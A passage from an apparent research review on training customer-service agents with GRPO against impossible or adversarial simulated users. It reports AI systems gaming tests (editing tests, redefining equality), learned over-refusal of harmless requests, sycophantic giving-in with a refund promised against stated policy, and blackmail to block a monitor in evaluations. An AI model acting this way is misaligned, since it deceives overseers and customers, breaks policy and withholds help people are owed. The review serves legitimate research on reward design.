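| 20 turns | −0.20 | −0.33 | 0.80 | +1.69 |
| 30 turns | −0.30 | −1.44 | −0.30 | −0.89 |

When all four attempts fail, training favours leaving after six turns. A penalty of 0.001 per turn would produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. A penalty too small to matter in an ordinary group therefore has its full effect when every attempt fails. Dr. GRPO, a variant, omits this division, so a small penalty has only a small effect.

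In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained retail agents to cope with broken tools, using a reward that avoids this problem. A completed task earned up to 1, with a deduction for long conversations. An unfinished task earned up to 0.3, depending on how many of the required actions the agent completed, with no deduction for length. Without this partial credit, 38% of the training tasks would have given the same reward for every attempt.

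With this reward, an agent facing an impossible request does better by completing the parts it can than by giving up. But partial credit can teach harmful behaviour. If a customer wants to cancel one booking and make another that turns out to be impossible, the agent earns credit for the cancellation even though the customer ends up with neither booking.

Chen and colleagues came closest to testing how impossible conversations affect a customer-service agent in training. In the last phase of training, they blocked every workable combination of tools in a quarter of conversations, so the agent could only explain the problem or transfer the customer to a human. They gave no reward for stopping, because that might have taught the agent to stop too soon. The transfer rate still rose from 23.7% before they introduced impossible tasks to 33.3% later in training. They don't treat this rise as evidence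 that the agent transferred the right customers.

The training did no visible harm. On 402 new tasks with working tools, a four-billion-parameter agent succeeded 64.3% of the time before training and 64.5% after. With unreliable tools, its success rate rose from 20.1% to 26.4%. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the impossible tasks, and it used an ordinary simulated customer who had nothing to do with the blocked tools.

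### Cheating on impossible tasks

A task may be impossible to complete honestly but still have a loophole. Suppose seven of eight attempts fail and the eighth earns 1 by exploiting the verifier. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the exploit's advantage is:

(1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ 2.65

Each honest attempt gets an advantage of −0.38. On a fair task that the agent completes half the time, each success gets only +1. GRPO gives rare successes a larger advantage whether or not they are honest, and with one success in sixteen attempts, that advantage rises to 3.87.

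If the agent stumbles on the exploit in 1% of attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts will include it. The other 92% provide no signal, so everything the agent learns from the task favours the exploit.

A simulated customer can create such a loophole by giving an order number and refusing to identify themselves. The agent might follow the policy in seven conversations, so the exchange never happens, then skip the identity check in the eighth and make the exchange. If the tools don't enforce the check, the final database is correct and the agent earns a reward of 1, so training teaches it to serve people it hasn't authenticated.

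Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often coding models cheat when they can't succeed honestly. They altered the tests for existing tasks to contradict the written instructions. One version changed a single expected result, and another added a test that demanded a second, incompatible result. They told the models to follow the instructions and to stop if they found a contradiction, so any model that passed had cheated.

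GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with incompatible tests. These tasks involve large codebases. On simpler programming problems with one changed result, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that checked for the test inputs, or redefined equality so that every comparison returned true.

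Models cheated somewhat more often after repeated rejection. When Zhong and colleagues told models which tests had failed and let them resubmit, the average cheating rate on the incompatible SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%. An agent whose customer rejects every proposal is in a similar position.

Letting the models flag the task for a human helped much more. GPT-5's cheating on those tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A customer-service agent might likewise cheat less if it can transfer customers with impossible requests. But if a transfer earns a reward of 0 and an exploit earns 1, reinforcement learning will gradually train the agent to use exploits instead of transfers.

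In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used GRPO to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The model's instructions hinted at exploits such as ending the program before the tests ran. In runs where the model learned to exploit the tests, it did so in almost every attempt by the end of training.

Those models also behaved worse outside coding. The evaluations included one scenario where a model could blackmail someone to block a new monitoring system, and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. Misalignment scores across the evaluations rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. Telling models during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable kept the scores low, even though they still cheated.

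*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) also used *ImpossibleBench* tasks as a test. The researchers first trained some models to follow written rules or values, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the models could cheat. The earlier training did not prevent cheating.

An impossible task may not lead an agent to cheat, because the agent has to find an exploit first. Jose and Stastny gave their model hints, but Gupta and Joshi describe a study without hints in which only two of eight models learned to tamper with their tests. They also describe another study in which cheating developed most readily when honest work seldom earned a reward. A user who makes honest success impossible creates the same condition.

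### When the user's verdict is wrong

False verdicts do less damage if they are random. Suppose one way of handling customers succeeds 80% of the time and another 40%, but the simulated customer denies each success with probability q. The reward for the better method averages 0.8(1 − q), and the reward for the worse one 0.4(1 − q). The gap between them is therefore:

(1 − q) × (0.8 − 0.4)

The same formula applies when the user makes success impossible in a randomly chosen share q of conversations. At q = 0.5, the gap between the methods halves from 0.4 to 0.2, but the better method still gets more reward.

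Rad and colleagues' equation also covers false approvals. It uses J, the share of good attempts that the verifier accepts minus the share of bad attempts it accepts. The average difference in GRPO advantage between a good attempt and a bad one is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The agent improves if J is positive, learns nothing if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative.

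The table applies this to a customer who demands a refund the policy forbids, so the correct response is to refuse. It assumes that the customer's verdict decides the agent's reward.

| How the customer judges the agent | Correct refusals accepted | Improper refunds accepted | J | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately | 100% | 0% | 1 | Refusing |
| Rejects half of all good work at random | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | Refusing, but more weakly |
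| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | Neither |
| Approves a quarter of all work at random | 25% | 25% | 0 | Neither |
| Dislikes refusals and rewards refunds | 20% | 90% | −0.7 | Granting the refund |

A simulator rewarded only for failure would move towards rejecting everything, which teaches the agent nothing. The reversal in the last row is more likely if the simulator has to let the agent succeed sometimes, as under a moderate-difficulty reward. J stays at zero if the simulator approves work at random, but becomes negative if it approves only when the agent gives in.

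Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a three-billion-parameter model to write Python while randomly flipping some of its rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

Random errors can still hurt the agent, particularly if training stops before it has had time to recover. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

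Errors that depend on the agent's conduct can do much more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a model on decimal arithmetic problems using verifiers that gave full marks to any answer containing a particular word, even if the result was wrong. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly correct answers, and accuracy levelled off below what accurate rewards achieved. When the word was "python", the model wrote code without running it and invented the output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

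False approvals that are rare at first can still lead to collapse, because the model learns to trigger them. An initial check of how often a simulated customer approves bad work may therefore miss the danger.

False rejections were less harmful in these experiments. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the model dropped the format and then learned normally. With customers, though, an agent may be rejected for a habit it should keep. For example, a simulated customer who marks down every agent that checks their identity would teach the agent to stop checking.

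### Learning to give in

In the refund example, suppose the agent refuses correctly in six conversations and grants the refund in two. If the customer approves only the refunds, each refund gets an advantage of +1.73 and each refusal gets −0.58, so the agent will grant more refunds in the next round. If it had refused all eight times, every reward would have been 0 and it would have learned nothing. A single refund among the eight can be enough to start training the agent to give in.

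A simulated customer who stays angry whatever the agent does has less influence on what the agent learns, because giving in gets no more reward than refusing. Zhou and colleagues, who included a permanently dissatisfied user among the defects they planted, explain how such a user can arise even when the simulator isn't rewarded for making agents fail. A developer builds a simulated user from the records of a real person who was unhappy with an earlier agent. The simulator treats that unhappiness as part of the person's character, so the simulated user distrusts the next agent even if it does good work. An agent scored on this user's satisfaction would get low scores whatever it did, so it would learn little from training.

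Language models already tend to agree with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training on human preferences can strengthen this tendency. If people often prefer answers that accept their premises, the reward model learns to favour agreement, and training against it makes the language model more agreeable. The paper proves that sycophancy increases when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the original model's highest-scoring answers. A customer who approves only when the agent gives in creates an extreme version of this condition.

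A public chatbot became too agreeable in a similar way. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic models mislead beginners, reports the developer's explanation. The developer had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings came from real users, who weren't trying to make the chatbot fail.

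In one conversation in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an agent gives in to a simulated customer who refuses to send photos as evidence and insists on a refund. The agent notes in its private reasoning that it can't directly authorise compensation without evidence, but tells the customer it will proceed with the refund. The paper also describes a baseline agent that kept to a "no evidence, no refund" policy and scored 1 out of 5 for satisfaction. If satisfaction were the reward, training would favour giving in.

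### False complaints about finished work

An agent can learn something useful from a customer's false complaint about finished work if the verifier compares databases. An agent that repeats or undoes the work fails, so GRPO reinforces checking the record first.

This works only if the verifier detects the harmful action. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) includes a case where it didn't, although the false report came from a tool rather than a user. Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of a user's eight coworkers. The first payment went through, but the payment tool returned a server error. In one attempt, the model checked its past payments, found the $200 and paid the other seven people. In another, it started again from the first coworker and paid that person twice.

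The verifier passed both attempts because it checked only that each coworker had been paid and that every payment was $200. If these attempts had been part of a GRPO group, they would have earned the same reward, so training would not have favoured the careful one. With a penalty for extra steps, it might even have favoured paying without checking. EVA-Bench compares fingerprints of the complete database, so it would have caught the second payment.

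Practice with unreliable tools can make this problem worse. In Chen and colleagues' training, an error message always meant that the tool had done nothing, so the agent could safely try again. Chen and colleagues also prompted the agent to retry a failed tool at least once before doing anything else. They acknowledge that real systems can fail after making part of a change. An agent that learned to retry automatically might repeat a payment after a false error message or a customer's false complaint.

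### Gibberish and abuse

The closest available evidence on gibberish comes from Bao and colleagues, who replaced some of the user's sentences with a marker for inaudible speech. Their simulated users still saw their own complete messages, so they didn't know what the agent had missed. At the highest setting, each sentence had a 40% chance of being lost. A fact stated three times would be lost every time in only 6% of cases, so an agent that kept asking the user to repeat it could still succeed.

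Constant gibberish is different because asking again doesn't help. If every conversation fails, the agent gets no signal. If only some conversations are nonsense, regardless of what the agent does, they reduce the reward gap in the same way as random false verdicts. Bao and colleagues found damage from partly masked speech, which suggests that even recoverable losses can make training less effective, but this doesn't show how much harm complete nonsense would do.

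Abuse affects training only through its effect on rewards. If a customer insults every agent but still provides the necessary facts, a database comparison rewards the agents that stay calm and finish the task. If the customer stops the insults and gives a higher rating whenever the agent offers money, training teaches the agent to pay off abusive customers.

There is some indirect evidence that imperfect users can be useful in training. *PersonaForge* (2026) gives simulated users memories, traits and flaws. The researchers removed these features in stages and trained a 27-billion-parameter agent each time. The agent's overall score fell from 80.3% to 78.9% without connected memories, and to 78.2% without flaws and traits as well. The second drop is small, and the flaws weren't specifically abusive.

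### Learning when to refuse

Impossible requests can be good training if a proper refusal earns reward. An ordinary pass-or-fail reward doesn't teach refusal. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) points out that when agents search for answers to questions, this kind of reward gives 0 to both a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know", so guessing is the better strategy because it sometimes succeeds.

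The paper's alternative gives a refusal a reward that depends on how likely the agent is to answer correctly. If that estimated chance is p, attempting an answer earns p on average and refusing earns:

1 − p − penalty for refusing too much

If we ignore the penalty, the agent earns more reward by answering when p, its chance of answering correctly, is above 0.5, and by refusing when p is below 0.5. For a question it would get right 10% of the time, refusing earns 0.9 and answering earns 0.1. The penalty changes during training to stop the agent from refusing everything.

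This reward depends on the agent's current ability, so a fair but very hard customer can look the same as an impossible one. Using it with adversarial users could teach the agent to refuse customers it might later have learned to help. The method reduces this risk by setting a minimum, such as 5%, for its estimate of the agent's success, but refusing would still earn a much higher reward than trying.

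An independent record of which requests are impossible would help, but the agent could still learn to refuse too often. Suppose a quarter of customers ask for something impossible, and the agent earns 1 for refusing them and 0 for refusing anyone else. If it can't tell the two groups apart, refusing everyone earns 0.25 on average, while trying to help everyone earns 0.75 times its solve rate on the possible tasks. Refusing everyone earns more whenever that solve rate is below one third. Adversarial users make this more likely by lowering the solve rate.

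*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a related problem in models that handle images as well as text. When the rewards for refusing and answering were unbalanced, models exploited the difference by refusing harmless or ambiguous requests.

Testing both kinds of task together can reveal this. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks that an agent should complete with tasks where it should hold back, and scores both decisions. Holding back can mean refusing, asking a question or not taking a risky action. The agent may have to use its tools before it can tell which kind it has, and if it acts too soon, it may be unable to undo the damage.

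Other researchers train models to recognise missing information. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) introduced a set of unsolvable mathematics problems. A problem may lack a necessary fact, set unrealistic conditions or have had its question removed. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used these problems to train a three-billion-parameter model with GRPO. When a problem had no answer, the model had to decline to guess, then either say what was missing or ask about it.

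The same rule could make some uncooperative customers useful for training. If a customer refused to identify themselves, the agent would pass by explaining why it needed identification and making no changes. The conversation would be a valid test because a competent agent could pass it. The rule would also reduce the simulator's incentive to refuse, since a refusal would no longer guarantee failure. But the verifier would need to confirm that the customer had withheld the information. Otherwise, the agent could pass by giving up on cooperative customers.

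### Do the lessons carry over to other users?

No published experiment appears to have trained the same agent against valid and invalid adversarial users and compared the results. The closest studies vary how realistic the simulated users are, then test the agents with other simulators or with people.

Phan and colleagues trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS, their simulator of realistic behaviour. They then tested both agents with nine simulated users that were not used in training, in eight environments, three of which were also new. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine users, averaging 29.54 compared with 26.10 for the other agent. The gain ranged from 1.46 points with Claude Opus 5 as the user to 4.55 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

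MIMESIS had learned some difficult behaviour, including making infeasible requests and withholding information. In that part of its training, an infeasible request had to conflict with a stated policy, and the user could withhold only facts it had. These rules kept the difficulty tied to the task, although the simulator could still go too far, as it did when it played Aarav Anderson. The comparison with GPT-5.5 shows that training against a more realistic user can produce a better agent, but it doesn't show whether the difficult behaviour caused the improvement.

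A simulated user that causes more failures isn't necessarily more realistic. On τ-bench, a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people. When three leading models played the user, its success rate was between 82.4% and 84.4%. With two small Qwen models that hadn't been trained as simulators, it was about 15 or 16 points lower than with people. A developer who chose the simulated user that caused the most failures would have chosen one of the small models.

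Phan and colleagues also tested a second training signal, which raised the average to 31.09. After each of the agent's replies, MIMESIS generated the user's private thoughts and next message. Another model turned these into a note on how the agent could have replied better. Training then reinforced the words in the agent's original reply, giving more weight to those that became more likely when the agent was given the note.

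Such coaching could make an invalid user more influential, because it still provides a signal when all attempts fail. If the simulated customer falsely believed that an exchange had failed, the note might include advice to repeat it. Phan and colleagues didn't test this, because they trained MIMESIS for realism rather than to make agents fail.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train copies of the same three-billion-parameter model, changing only the simulated user, and then tested the resulting assistants with people. One simulated user was a language model told to act like a person. Another was that same language model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Judge models scored each training conversation.

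In the human study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At each turn, they saw replies from two assistants and chose the better one. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, so the training made no measurable difference. The assistant trained with the more realistic user won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the role-playing user.

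The assistant trained with the role-playing user improved a great deal by the measure used in training, as the table of judge scores out of 100 shows. The last column gives the scores of the assistant trained with the more realistic user.

| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with realistic user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
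| Realistic user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second realistic user, not used in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants scored almost the same with the role-playing user, but nearly 10 points apart with the realistic users, who more often withheld information or expressed themselves ambiguously. Testing only with the training simulator would therefore have missed a large difference in how well the assistants handled other users.

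The same could happen with adversarial users, but Suh and colleagues' assistants wrote text without using tools, and none of the simulated users tried to make them fail. Their results show only that realistic difficulty can help with real people.

A single test partway through training could also give the wrong answer about which simulator trains the better agent. In an exploratory experiment, Bao and colleagues trained one agent with a smaller simulator and another with a larger one. After four passes through the training data, each agent did better than the other with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed.

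Longer conversations give an unrealistic user more opportunities to mislead the agent. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, proved a limit on how far an agent's performance with a simulator can differ from its performance with real users. If the conversation has H turns, the reward per turn is at most R, and δᵢ measures how much the simulated and real users' responses differ at turn i, counting from zero, then:

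difference in total reward ≤ R × [Hδ₀ + (H − 1)δ₁ + … + δ_(H−1)]

A difference at the first turn counts most because it can affect every later turn. In a ten-turn conversation, refusing to give a name at the first turn counts ten times as much as an equally unusual response at the last. If the difference is the same at every turn, doubling the length from 10 to 20 turns raises the limit almost fourfold, from 55Rδ to 210Rδ.

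This is a worst-case limit, so the actual difference may be much smaller. It applies equally to users who are too lenient and users who are too hostile. Wang and colleagues were mainly concerned with lenient simulators, which accept wrong answers or reveal the solution, so the agent learns to exploit them instead of doing the task.
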